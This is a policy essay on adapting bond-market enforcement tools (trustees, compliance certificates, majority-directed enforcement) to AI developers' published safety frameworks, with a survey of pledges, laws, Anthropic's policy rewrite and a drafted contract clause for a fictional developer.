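# Trustees, officer certificates and controlling parties as ways to enforce AI developers' published safety commitments

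## What AI developers promise, and how bondholders solve a similar problem

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish promises about safety. They describe which abilities in a model they would treat as dangerous, what protections they will put in place before releasing such a model, and sometimes when they would stop work. Here, a published commitment is any public statement by a developer about what it will or will not do for safety. Millions of people have a stake in whether developers keep these commitments, because they would suffer the losses from a large AI-assisted cyberattack or an engineered pathogen, but hardly any of them could sue if a developer broke one.

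Bond markets have dealt with a similar problem for well over a century. A company that sells bonds may owe money to thousands of lenders, each with too small a holding to police the borrower. Usually, a trustee is appointed to act for all the lenders, company officers regularly certify that the company has kept its promises, and a majority of the lenders can tell the trustee what to do. These arrangements are settled law and practice for bonds. Nobody appears to have published a proposal that combines them for AI developers, so any claim about how they would work there is an inference from the bond case. Some may transfer badly, because a broken safety promise may leave no outward sign, whereas a lender knows on the due date if a payment hasn't arrived.

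### Inside a safety framework

AI developers make their most detailed commitments in safety frameworks, which are published policies that set risk thresholds for their models and the safeguards required at each threshold. METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous abilities in AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its first framework that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published one.

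A framework is a set of if-then rules. The developer identifies ways a model could contribute to a catastrophe, most often by helping someone make a biological weapon or mount a cyberattack, or by automating AI research. For each danger, it sets a threshold by describing an ability that would make the danger serious. It then tests its models. If a model reaches a threshold, the rules require safeguards. The two main kinds are security around the model's weights (the learned numbers that let anyone who steals them run the model) and limits on what users can get the model to do.

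*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), from ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, defines two levels of capability. A "High" model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before deploying it. A "Critical" model could open new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have them in place while the model is still in development. A model counts as High if, for example, it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat.

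According to METR, all twelve companies describe safeguards for deployment, some form of accountability, and a procedure for revising the policy. Eleven cover the security of weights. Nine set capability thresholds, so the other three (Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA) have frameworks only in a loose sense. Nine give conditions for halting a deployment, and eight for halting development. Only seven commit to tests that draw out a model's full abilities. Without such tests, a developer may not discover that its model has reached a threshold.

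Every company has a procedure for revising its policy, which also matters because the companies use it. Anthropic's policy went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. In the first, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), describes a "voluntary framework" and separates what the company plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. It describes the company's roadmap goals as "not hard commitments but rather public goals". It keeps a narrower promise to delay, which applies if Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. OpenAI was rewriting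 its framework in August 2026, as its models approached or crossed the framework's thresholds, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

AI changes so fast that a developer may have good reasons to revise its policy, but a promise that the developer can rewrite alone gives others little to rely on. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) identified other weaknesses. It found that five leading companies had fuller frameworks than before, but judged that these frameworks "have weak teeth" because they sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, truly independent audits and clear authority to decide.

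### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

Most of these frameworks grew out of two rounds of pledges to governments. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments that seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made in July 2023. The companies would have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find faults (red-teaming). They would share information about risks, guard unreleased model weights, reward people who reported flaws, develop ways to mark AI-generated audio and images, and publish what their models could and could not do. They would also research social risks and use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

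The White House called these commitments voluntary and "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the companies intended to keep them until regulation covered the same issues. Some of the commitments called for outside oversight, but nobody had settled who would do the auditing or hold the companies to account, according to an Associated Press report published by PBS as *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023).

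Sixteen companies made the second round of pledges in May 2024, around a summit in Seoul. The text, as reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), comes much closer to a rule. Each company promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, to explain how it would keep risks below them and, in the extreme case, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The companies and governments also wrote that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. Each company was to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in early 2025.

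That last promise had a deadline, which makes it the closest thing in this history to a payment falling due. Four more companies joined after Seoul, bringing the total to twenty. In December 2025, months after the deadline, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed six that had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had published only a summary of its existing governance practices, and Samsung only a framework for AI that runs on devices. Anyone could see which companies had missed the deadline, but the Seoul text gave nobody a remedy, so the breaches had no particular consequence.

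### Scoring the White House commitments from outside

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough attempt to measure how well companies kept the first round of promises. It covers all sixteen signatories, including eight companies that joined in September 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024. The researchers broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats, and scored each company on each one, giving 480 scores. They accepted only material that the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024. Two researchers scored everything separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, about 76 percent, and the whole team then discussed the rest. The researchers blamed much of the initial disagreement on the vague wording of the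 commitments.

The companies scored 53 percent on average. OpenAI came first with 83, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Apple came last with 13, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other ten companies.

Security for model weights scored lowest of the eight commitments. Wang and colleagues give its average as 17 percent in the abstract and 23 percent in the results. The figures differ because of Palantir, which they list in the text among eleven companies that scored zero but give full marks in their table.

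A zero means that the researchers found no sufficient public evidence, so a company could be doing everything it promised without publishing anything about it. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, and companies have a decent reason to keep quiet about how they secure their model weights. Some other scores are too high. The commitment on marking AI-generated media averages 92 percent partly because half of the companies make no audio or image models and so pass automatically. The researchers also gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company did something contrary elsewhere. For example, Meta gets the point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms stops anyone from detecting exploitation there.

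The average of 53 percent therefore measures how much compliance a diligent outsider could confirm from public documents, on a fairly charitable reading. It does not mean that companies broke half their promises. It may be the more useful number here, because it reflects what interested people outside the company can find out.

The study also shows a problem with companies reporting on themselves without a specific recipient. Salesforce cited its bug bounty programme as evidence that it rewards outsiders who find flaws, but did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems, so Wang and colleagues withheld the point. They were more positive about a web page where Anthropic lists the actions it has taken on each of its commitments. They propose that companies publish a report on each commitment, for instance six months after making it, in a form that outsiders can verify.

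### Why the people affected cannot enforce

Even if good evidence showed a clear breach, the many dispersed people affected by a developer's conduct would still have trouble doing anything about it.

The people an AI developer's safety commitments are meant to protect usually have no contract with the developer. Someone who reads a safety framework on a company's website has agreed to nothing with the company and has given nothing in return for the promise. Paying customers do have a contract, but a developer has little reason to write its safety framework into the terms of service. Without a contract, a person needs some other legal claim. In American federal courts, they also need standing, which requires an injury that is concrete, particular to the plaintiff, traceable to the defendant, and redressable by a court. A slightly higher chance of a cyberattack, shared with the whole population,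 probably would not qualify. Statutes such as California's Senate Bill 53 have begun to oblige large developers to comply with their own frameworks, but a duty under public law does not by itself give each member of the public a right to sue.

Cost is another obstacle. Suppose, with invented figures, that a suit would cost $2 million and would make a developer repair its safeguards, sparing each of five million people an expected loss of $10. Together they would gain $50 million, so the suit is worth bringing, but anyone who brought it alone would spend $2 million to gain $10. In general, if *n* people each gain *b* from a suit that costs *c*, the group should want the suit whenever *nb* is greater than *c*, but a lone member has reason to pay for it only if *b* is greater than *c*. Each person also does best if somebody else sues, because the repaired safeguards protect everyone whether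 or not they paid. Economists call this a collective-action problem. It also affects the discovery of breaches, since an investigation costs money and its results benefit people who did not fund it.

(Developers have a collective-action problem of their own, and the two are easy to confuse. Anthropic gives such a problem as its reason for the 2026 rewrite: if one developer pauses while the others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace. That problem concerns what a developer can afford to promise. The stakeholders' problem concerns who will hold it to whatever it did promise.)

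A class action deals with the arithmetic above, because one plaintiff sues for many and the lawyers often cover the cost in return for a share of the proceeds. But it pools claims that people already have, so pooling five million people does not help if none of them has a contract or a recognised injury. It also works best for recovering money after a loss, whereas a safety commitment is meant to prevent the loss.

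### How a bond deals with scattered lenders

Suppose a shipping company wants to borrow $500 million. No single lender wants to lend that much, so the company sells bonds to several thousand buyers, who then trade them with one another. A retired teacher holds $10,000 worth. If the company gets into trouble and a $1 million lawsuit would raise the bondholders' total recovery by $50 million, her share of the gain would be $1,000. She will not sue, for the same reason that nobody in the previous example would.

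The company therefore signs an indenture, the contract that sets a bond's terms and appoints a trustee to act for all bondholders. The trustee is usually a bank or a trust company. In the United States, the Trust Indenture Act of 1939 requires a trustee for most corporate bonds sold to the public.

Besides the promise to pay interest and principal, the indenture contains covenants, which are promises to do or not do other things. For example, the shipping company might promise not to pledge its fleet to another lender. The contract also lists events of default, which are the breaches that allow remedies. For most covenants, the company first gets notice and a cure period, which is time to fix the breach.

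Each year the company sends the trustee a compliance certificate, signed by a senior officer, stating that the company has kept its obligations or listing those it has not kept. Before a default, the trustee does little beyond what the indenture spells out and does not send anyone to inspect the ships, so it relies heavily on the certificate.

If an event of default occurs, the trustee can sue on behalf of all the bondholders, and commonly it can declare the whole debt due at once. Holders of a majority of the bonds, by value, may direct how the trustee uses these powers, and they can waive many kinds of breach. An individual holder gives up most of her right to sue alone but can still sue for her own overdue payments. The company pays the trustee's fees, and if it cannot, the trustee takes them out of what it recovers before the bondholders receive anything. The retired teacher and all the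 other bondholders therefore share the cost, and none of them can leave it to the others.

### The parts that matter for AI

The third column below is a reading of what developers already do and involves some judgement.

| Part of a bond | Its use to lenders | Nearest thing at AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Indenture and covenants | Fixed promises that the company cannot rewrite alone | A safety framework, which the developer can revise; at Anthropic the board approves changes |
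| Events of default and cure periods | An agreed list of breaches with consequences, and time to repair them | Thresholds at which safeguards fall due; no list of breaches and consequences among the nine elements METR identifies |
| Compliance certificate | A yearly answer over an officer's signature | Self-published reports; Anthropic also plans a roughly annual outside review of whether it followed its own procedures |
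| Trustee | One party with the right and the budget to enforce for everyone | Internal bodies and outside reviewers, without a general right to enforce for the public |
| Controlling party (the majority) | A known answer to who may direct the trustee, waive a breach or stop enforcement | The developer's own executives and board |
| Payment stream | A default that anyone can see | None |

The last row causes the most trouble. A debt has scheduled payments, called its payment stream, so bondholders can tell without any judgement whether a payment was missed, and they can demand the money if it was. A safety commitment provides neither a test like this nor a sum to demand. Enforcement therefore has to rely more on the certificate than it does for a bond, and somebody has to decide what the trustee could ask a court for.

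The table also omits the shipping company's reason for signing. It wants to borrow $500 million, and buyers would demand a higher interest rate, or refuse to buy, if the bonds lacked these protections. The people a safety commitment protects are not lending the developer money, so they can't pressure it in this way. A developer's incentive to sign would have to come from elsewhere, perhaps from investors, large customers, insurers or a government.

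### A running example

Wexcombe is a fictional AI developer with a safety framework much like the real ones. The framework includes a threshold for cyber abilities and this commitment: *Wexcombe will release no model that reaches its cyber threshold until outside testers find the safeguards adequate, and it will publish their report within 30 days of release.*

This is a fairly good promise by the standards of published frameworks, since it names an event, an outside check and a date. The duty to publish works rather like a duty to make a payment. If Wexcombe has announced that a model reached the threshold and no report has appeared by day 31, anyone can see the breach. The duty to wait for the testers is harder to check because it depends on judgements, and Wexcombe makes the first one itself when it decides whether a model has reached the threshold. OpenAI faced that decision in August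 2026 and chose to tell the public. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI could not rule out critical cyber abilities in its coming model Astra, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments. If Wexcombe's staff looked at similar results and decided that the model fell just short of the threshold, no testers would come in, no report would fall due, and nobody outside the company would know that there had been a decision to make.

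The timing is also flawed, because even if Wexcombe keeps its promise exactly, the public may not see the testers' findings until 30 days after the model's release, when attackers have already had a month to use it.

Wexcombe also chooses the testers, decides what "adequate" means, and can replace the whole commitment with a weaker one by updating a web page. A security researcher who notices on day 31 that the report is missing can write a blog post about it or ask Wexcombe for the report, but Wexcombe can decline to answer.

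## Turning a published policy into a duty owed to someone

Wexcombe can decline to answer the security researcher because it owes her nothing. Appointing a trustee wouldn't change that by itself, since a trustee can enforce only a duty that already exists. Somebody first has to turn the commitment on Wexcombe's web page into a duty it owes to someone. Existing law offers several ways to do this. Apart from statutes, none seems to have a track record with safety frameworks, so most of what follows about private arrangements for AI is inferred from how the same tools work elsewhere.

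### Private ways to create the duty

The most direct way to create this duty is to copy the indenture. The developer signs a contract promising a trustee that it will keep the commitment. American courts generally enforce a promise only if the other side gives something in return, called consideration, but the trustee's promise to serve is enough. The developer then owes its duty to the trustee, and neither can change the terms without the other's consent.

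The parties can agree otherwise, and a developer would be tempted to ask for that. Suppose Wexcombe promised to follow its framework "as Wexcombe may amend it from time to time". A court might well find that Wexcombe had promised nothing, because a promise its maker can escape at will is illusory. Employers have run into this problem with arbitration agreements. In *Carey v. 24 Hour Fitness* (2012), a federal appeals court refused to hold an employee to such an agreement because the employer could rewrite it retroactively. In *In re Halliburton* (2002), the Supreme Court of Texas upheld one because the employer had to give ten days' notice before ending the scheme and could not apply a change to a dispute it already knew about. Both limits would suit a safety commitment.

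A contract can also give rights to people who never signed it. The usual American test is in section 302 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a summary of contract law that courts often follow. An outsider can enforce a promise if giving them that right fits what the parties intended and either the promise would pay off a debt owed to the outsider or the person receiving the promise meant the outsider to benefit. Anyone else who benefits is an "incidental" beneficiary and has no claim. Suppose a hospital group buys access to Wexcombe's model, and the contract states that Wexcombe's cyber commitment is for the benefit of the hospitals' patients, who may enforce it. The patients could probably sue, but people who just live near the hospitals could not.

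Courts have been wary of extending such rights to the general public. In *H. R. Moch Co. v. Rensselaer Water Co.* (1928), a water company had promised a city enough pressure at its fire hydrants. The pressure failed, a warehouse burned down, and New York's highest court held that the owner could not sue on the city's contract. Clear wording can overcome this reluctance, but then the developer faces millions of possible plaintiffs and has a strong reason not to sign. Under section 311, the parties who sign can also usually change or cancel the promise until the beneficiary relies on it, sues on it, or accepts it at their request. Patients who have never heard of the promise will not have done any of these things, so the parties could usually still cancel it.

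In England and Australia, a company can bind itself without any counterparty. It signs a deed poll, a formal one-sided promise that the people it describes can enforce without giving anything in return. Bidders in Australian takeovers often sign one promising all of the target's shareholders that they will pay for the shares, so thousands of people who never dealt with the bidder get a right to be paid. An AI developer could make its deed in favour of a trustee, its customers or some other defined group, and could not revoke it alone unless the deed reserved that power. (This is less useful in the United States. California and New York have both abolished the legal effect of a seal, the old formality that did similar work there, so a developer in either state would probably have to choose English or Australian law for the deed, or take something in return for its promise.)

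A developer could instead put the commitment in its charter, the document that sets out what the company may do. A charter provision binds the company and its directors, and shareholders can sue if either ignores it. In Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, an amendment generally needs a board resolution and the approval of a majority of the voting shares. The charter can make amendments harder, for example by also requiring the consent of a trustee who holds a special share.

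A general statement of purpose in a charter is much weaker. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against a stated public benefit. But in an unlisted Delaware company, only holders of at least 2 percent of the shares can sue over that balance. Anthropic (2026) announced a funding round that valued it at $965 billion, so a 2 percent stake would be worth $19.3 billion. In a listed company, $2 million worth of shares is enough to sue.

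A statute binds every developer it covers, including those that would never have agreed to it, and only the legislature can change it. The duty is usually owed to the state, so an official decides whether to enforce it.

### What public authorities can already enforce

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices, and a broken public pledge may be one. *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023), a legal commentary published four days after the White House pledges, argues that the FTC could enforce them on this basis. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The FTC looks at the overall impression the statement gives them, so hedged wording doesn't necessarily protect a company. It has brought cases against companies that falsely claimed to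 follow voluntary codes, such as the former Safe Harbor programme for sending Europeans' data to the United States. But most of its privacy cases settled, so courts have rarely tested its reasoning.

A safety framework would be a harder case. The FTC would have to show that a commitment about, say, cyber thresholds mattered to people choosing a chatbot. For a first offence, it can usually get only an order to stop, with fines of over $50,000 per violation if the company breaks that order. Members of the public can't sue under the FTC Act. States have similar laws, and California's lets people sue if they lost money because of the deception, which might include a paying customer but not a bystander.

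Deception law concerns a mismatch between what a company tells people and what it does. If a developer sincerely makes a promise and later announces that it will no longer keep it, there may be no mismatch to punish.

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, goes further by making a developer's own framework binding. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with at least 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must write, publish and comply with a framework for catastrophic risks (Kodama and Chen, 2026, *Frontier AI safety regulations*). Failing to comply can cost up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) notes that false and misleading statements can also bring penalties, and that only the state's attorney general can enforce the statute. Employees who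 report a violation to the attorney general are protected from retaliation, which matters because outsiders would rarely see a violation themselves.

The developer can still rewrite the framework without anyone's permission. It must review the text every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Suppose Wexcombe is large enough for the statute to apply. It drops its promise about outside testers on 1 March, releases an untested model on 2 March, and publishes the new text with its reasons on 31 March. On a plain reading, Wexcombe has complied with its framework throughout. The attorney general might argue that leaving the old text online during March misled the public, but Wexcombe could avoid that argument by publishing the new text on 1 March.

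New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen describe it as broadly similar to the California law, though it requires a more detailed framework and reports of safety incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and a Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code's safety chapter, which requires them to adopt a framework, implement it and keep it up to date. Meta declined to sign, so it must show that it complies by other means. Signatories can amend their frameworks, but this doesn't change the Act's requirements, so a developer that weakened its framework too far could break European law even while following that framework. California's statute lacks this protection against weakened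 frameworks.

| Law | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty | Dates | Limit on rewriting a policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC Act, deceptive practices | FTC | Usually an order first, then over $50,000 per violation of the order | In force | New statements must not mislead |
| California SB 53 | State attorney general only | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 | Publish the change and a justification within 30 days |
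| New York RAISE Act | State attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Takes effect January 2027 | Similar to California's |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | European Commission | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | Give reasons for changes, and stay within the Act |

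The American penalties are small for companies of this size. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Anthropic's revenue was nearing $20 billion a year in early 2026. At that rate, a company takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. The European maximum penalty on the same revenue would be $600 million.

### How Anthropic rewrote its policy

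None of these laws stopped Anthropic from making the best-known rewrite of a safety framework. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge.

The pledge always allowed exceptions. The first version allowed one only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. GovAI points out that the second version went further. If a rival passed one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own, provided that it acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to regulate. Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards that it might lower if rivals didn't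 match them. In version 3.0, it starts from weaker ones and promises to do more if its rivals do, or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic did not lower its existing safeguards. It also added Risk Reports every three to six months, which cover some models it uses only internally and explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. An outside reviewer must examine a report if it covers a model capable of dramatically speeding up AI research and Anthropic has cut important information from the public version.

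Anthropic's main reason was the fear that a lone pause would let less careful rivals set the pace. In its announcement, the company also admitted that thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but even a lengthy laboratory trial did not show that the risk was high. Some of the safeguards that higher thresholds seemed to require were also out of reach. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which had judged that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible".

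Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, gave a more awkward reason for it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). The old policy would have required a pause or a slowdown if Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls. Making such promises enforceable would presumably increase that pressure, because crossing a threshold would then carry a heavier penalty.

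Critics mostly objected to what Anthropic had led people to believe. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thanks the company for admitting in advance that it would not keep the pledge, but argues that it broke promises on which people had relied. He quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, who rebuked a sceptic by insisting that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". He also quotes Oliver Habryka, a critic of the company, who says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Karnofsky replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy, but accepts that it is responsible for the impression that it couldn't.

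The two sides disagree less than it seems. Habryka himself called the old policy unworkable and thought that abandoning it was right. GovAI came to a similar view because it had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, but it worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Much of the remaining dispute is about whether Anthropic should face consequences for having made the promise.

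The law would probably not impose a duty to keep a published safety commitment. American courts sometimes enforce a promise because someone reasonably relied on it, even if that person gave nothing in return. But someone who took a job at Anthropic because of its safety pledge would have to explain why it was reasonable to rely on a document that the company had reserved the right to revise.

No one outside Anthropic's management and board could have blocked the change either. Under Anthropic's rules, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the directors. Version 3.2, in April 2026, gave the Trust power to approve outside reviewers and to request a review. Under version 3.4, from July, Anthropic still only has to consult the Trust before changing the policy.

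### Rules that would restrain a rewrite

Indentures usually let the company and the trustee fix mistakes or add protections by themselves, but require bondholders to approve changes that hurt them. Similarly, a developer could be free to strengthen a safety commitment at any time and restricted only from weakening it.

The mildest restraint is to require notice of changes. Anthropic promises to publish each new version of its policy by the day it takes effect, which is better than California's deadline of 30 days afterwards but still leaves no time to object. A rule requiring 60 days' notice would give employees, customers and regulators that time. It would also prevent a developer from discovering a problem and removing the relevant promise the next day. But the developer could still ignore every objection and make the change once the 60 days had passed.

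A trustee whose consent was necessary could refuse a change to the policy. But a bank's trust department knows nothing about AI safeguards. It might refuse every change to avoid blame for approving a bad one, or approve every change because the developer pays its fees. The contract would therefore have to include a test for the trustee to apply and funding for technical advice. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 proposal for federal legislation from the advocacy group ARI, contains a possible test. A regulator could relax technical standards as safety research advanced, but never so far that the public had a lower margin of safety than before. ARI wants this floor because developers can now revise their commitments at will. A private trustee could apply the same test to a single developer.

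The third restraint is a freeze on weakening a promise while there is an unresolved allegation that the developer has broken it. Otherwise the developer could respond to the allegation by deleting the promise. If any complaint triggered the freeze, anyone could delay a sensible amendment, so only the trustee's written allegations should count, and the freeze should have a time limit. For disputes about whether a safeguard is adequate, ARI proposes that the developer halt further development or deployment until someone resolves the dispute, which would burden the developer far more than freezing the text.

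Two episodes at Anthropic can be used to test these rules. According to the company's public log (Anthropic, 2026), it found in 2024 that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It disclosed this in October when it published version 2.0 of its policy, which extended the interval to six months. It judged that the delay had posed minimal risk and had produced better evaluations. On 14 May 2025, version 2.2 narrowed the security standard in ASL-3, Anthropic's third tier of safeguards, so that it no longer covered model theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the change barely affected the risk because so few employees could carry out such a theft. It activated ASL-3 for the first time later that month.

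| Amendment | 60 days' notice | Trustee's consent | Freeze during an alleged breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024: evaluations every six months instead of three | Delay only | Probably granted | Blocks the change until someone settles the missed deadline |
| May 2025: ASL-3 no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Anthropic must meet the old standard at first, or activate ASL-3 later | Depends on whether the trustee accepts Anthropic's view of the threat | No effect without an allegation |
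| February 2026: pledge to pause dropped | Two months for objections | The only rule that could stop it | No effect without an allegation |

The entries are guesses about events that never happened, but they suggest that the rules serve quite different purposes. Notice would have mattered most in May 2025, when the new text arrived just before the standard came into use. The freeze would have caught the most harmless of the three changes. A trustee whose consent was required could have stopped the 2026 rewrite, though a sensible one might well have agreed to it, since even some critics thought the old pledge unworkable. The trustee could at least have asked for something in return, such as outside review of every Risk Report.

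### Whether companies would promise less

If a developer can't easily take a promise back, it may make a smaller one. Karnofsky writes that he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" first policy if he had expected people to treat later revisions as dishonourable. He was responding only to the prospect of harm to reputation, and the prospect of a lawsuit would presumably make a company even more cautious.

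Anthropic's response to SB 53 also supports the objection. Shortly before the statute took effect, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it, and kept its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Gallagher, whose article draws on the Midas Project's tracking of AI companies' policies, calls the compliance document "significantly thinner" and points out that it attaches no binding safeguards to its risk tiers. Anthropic says it deals with legal requirements elsewhere because the Responsible Scaling Policy covers only its most central measures. That is a reasonable way to organise documents, but it means the law doesn't cover the stronger promises.

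Corporate borrowers also drop enforceable promises when they can. Most large loans to heavily indebted American companies no longer include covenants that require the borrower to pass regular financial tests, because lenders competing for business stopped insisting on them. Borrowers still make some enforceable promises because lenders won't lend without them.

A smaller promise can still protect people better if the company is more likely to keep it. Let *s* be the protection a promise gives if kept, and *p* the chance that the company keeps it when doing so is expensive. The expected protection is *p* × *s*. If enforcement raises the chance from *p*₀ to *p*₁, *s* can fall to *p*₀/*p*₁ of its original value before the public is worse off. For example, if enforcement raised the chance from 20 to 80 percent (invented figures), a promise a quarter as strong would protect people equally well.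 For pledges to pause, *p*₀ may be very low. Karnofsky doesn't believe that any leading AI company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy.

This calculation leaves out the good an unenforceable promise can do. Karnofsky credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons, because a public goal got many busy teams to cooperate. He thinks embarrassment at falling short was enough to do this. It would be a loss if lawyers removed every such goal from a framework for fear of lawsuits.

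A developer could avoid that loss by publishing ambitious goals alongside a short list of enforceable promises. But the enforceable list might contain almost nothing, as Gallagher's account of the compliance document suggests. A legal minimum like ARI's would prevent this. Without one, whoever persuaded the developer to sign, such as an investor or a large customer, would have to apply the pressure, which they could do by refusing to deal if the list was empty.

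Some companies weaken their promises because they fear that rivals won't make the same ones. Mowshowitz argues that a company whose commitment depends on what others do should say so openly. A contract can state the condition and let the trustee decide whether rivals have met it. Rivals could also be bound by shared rules. A writer posting as Mark on the Effective Altruism Forum proposes an industry body, supervised by the government and modelled on the one that regulates American stockbrokers. It could require every member to test its models before release.

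The objection that enforceable promises would be fewer and narrower is probably right, though one executive's recollection and one company's compliance document are thin evidence for the size of the effect. It is strongest against promises about particular safeguards years ahead, where a company may commit itself to the wrong thing. It is much weaker against promises to get a model tested, publish the result and give notice of changes. These cost less and are unlikely to become harmful as the technology develops, so they are the sensible place to start.

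### The clause that binds Wexcombe

Wexcombe's commitment is mostly of this procedural kind. Suppose a large customer insists on something enforceable before it signs a contract, and Wexcombe makes this agreement with a trustee:

> 1. Wexcombe promises the Trustee that it will release no model that reaches the Cyber Threshold until outside testers find the safeguards adequate, and that it will publish their report within 30 days of release.
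> 2. The schedule to this agreement defines the Cyber Threshold. Changing that definition counts as changing the promise.
> 3. Wexcombe may strengthen the promise at any time by written notice to the Trustee.
> 4. Wexcombe may weaken the promise only after publishing the new text and its reasons for 60 days and then obtaining the Trustee's written consent. The Trustee must consent if it concludes, on independent technical advice, that the change leaves the public no less safe.
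> 5. After the Trustee alleges a breach in writing, no weakening takes effect for 90 days, unless the parties settle the allegation sooner. No weakening takes effect while a court is considering the allegation, and no weakening excuses an earlier breach.
> 6. Only the Trustee may enforce this agreement.

In return, the Trustee promises to monitor the commitment and to keep Wexcombe's confidential information secret, which supplies the consideration.

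Clause 2 prevents Wexcombe from avoiding its commitment by raising the threshold that triggers it. The original commitment referred to "its cyber threshold", which Wexcombe defines elsewhere in its framework. Wexcombe could therefore have raised the threshold so high that the commitment never applied to a model, without changing the commitment's wording.

Under Clause 4, if a competitor has already released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, Wexcombe can argue that waiting for testers no longer protects anybody. The Trustee decides, with help from its own advisers, whether that is true.

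Clause 6 protects Wexcombe from lawsuits by millions of possible plaintiffs, and Wexcombe would probably refuse to sign without that protection. The clause also leaves the public with no remedy of its own if the Trustee does nothing. It is also unclear for whom the Trustee holds the promise, though a purpose trust might resolve this.

If Wexcombe edits its web page 20 days after releasing a model, it still owes the testers' report on day 30, and on day 31 the Trustee can sue for it. The Trustee can do this only if it knows the model reached the threshold, and Wexcombe is still the first to judge whether it did.

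## Defining breach when there is no payment to miss

A bond trustee has less trouble with the most important promise in an indenture, the promise to pay. Suppose the shipping company owes its bondholders $15 million of interest on 1 June. The promise has a date, so on 2 June nobody can argue that the company still has time. It has an amount, so $14 million isn't enough. People outside the company can see a breach because the money hasn't reached their accounts. Identifying the breach takes no judgement, since a clerk with a bank statement would reach the same answer as a panel of judges. Even so, indentures commonly give the company 30 days to make a missed interest payment before it becomes an event of default.

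Safety commitments range from a promise to publish a report by a certain day, which has most of these properties, to a promise to take safety seriously, which has none.

### Five kinds of commitment

It helps to sort safety commitments by what an outsider would have to prove to show a breach, though lawyers have no standard way of classifying them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) quotes enough of twelve companies' frameworks to supply a real example of each kind.

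The easiest breach to prove is a missed deadline. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, promises "annual external audits to verify compliance with the Framework". If a year passes without an audit, G42 has broken its promise. But while a payment has a set amount, the promised audit has no minimum scope, so one that took an afternoon might satisfy the promise. Outsiders also depend on G42 or the auditor to tell them whether an audit took place. Microsoft promises to re-evaluate its models at least every six months, but perhaps only its own staff would know if it skipped a round.

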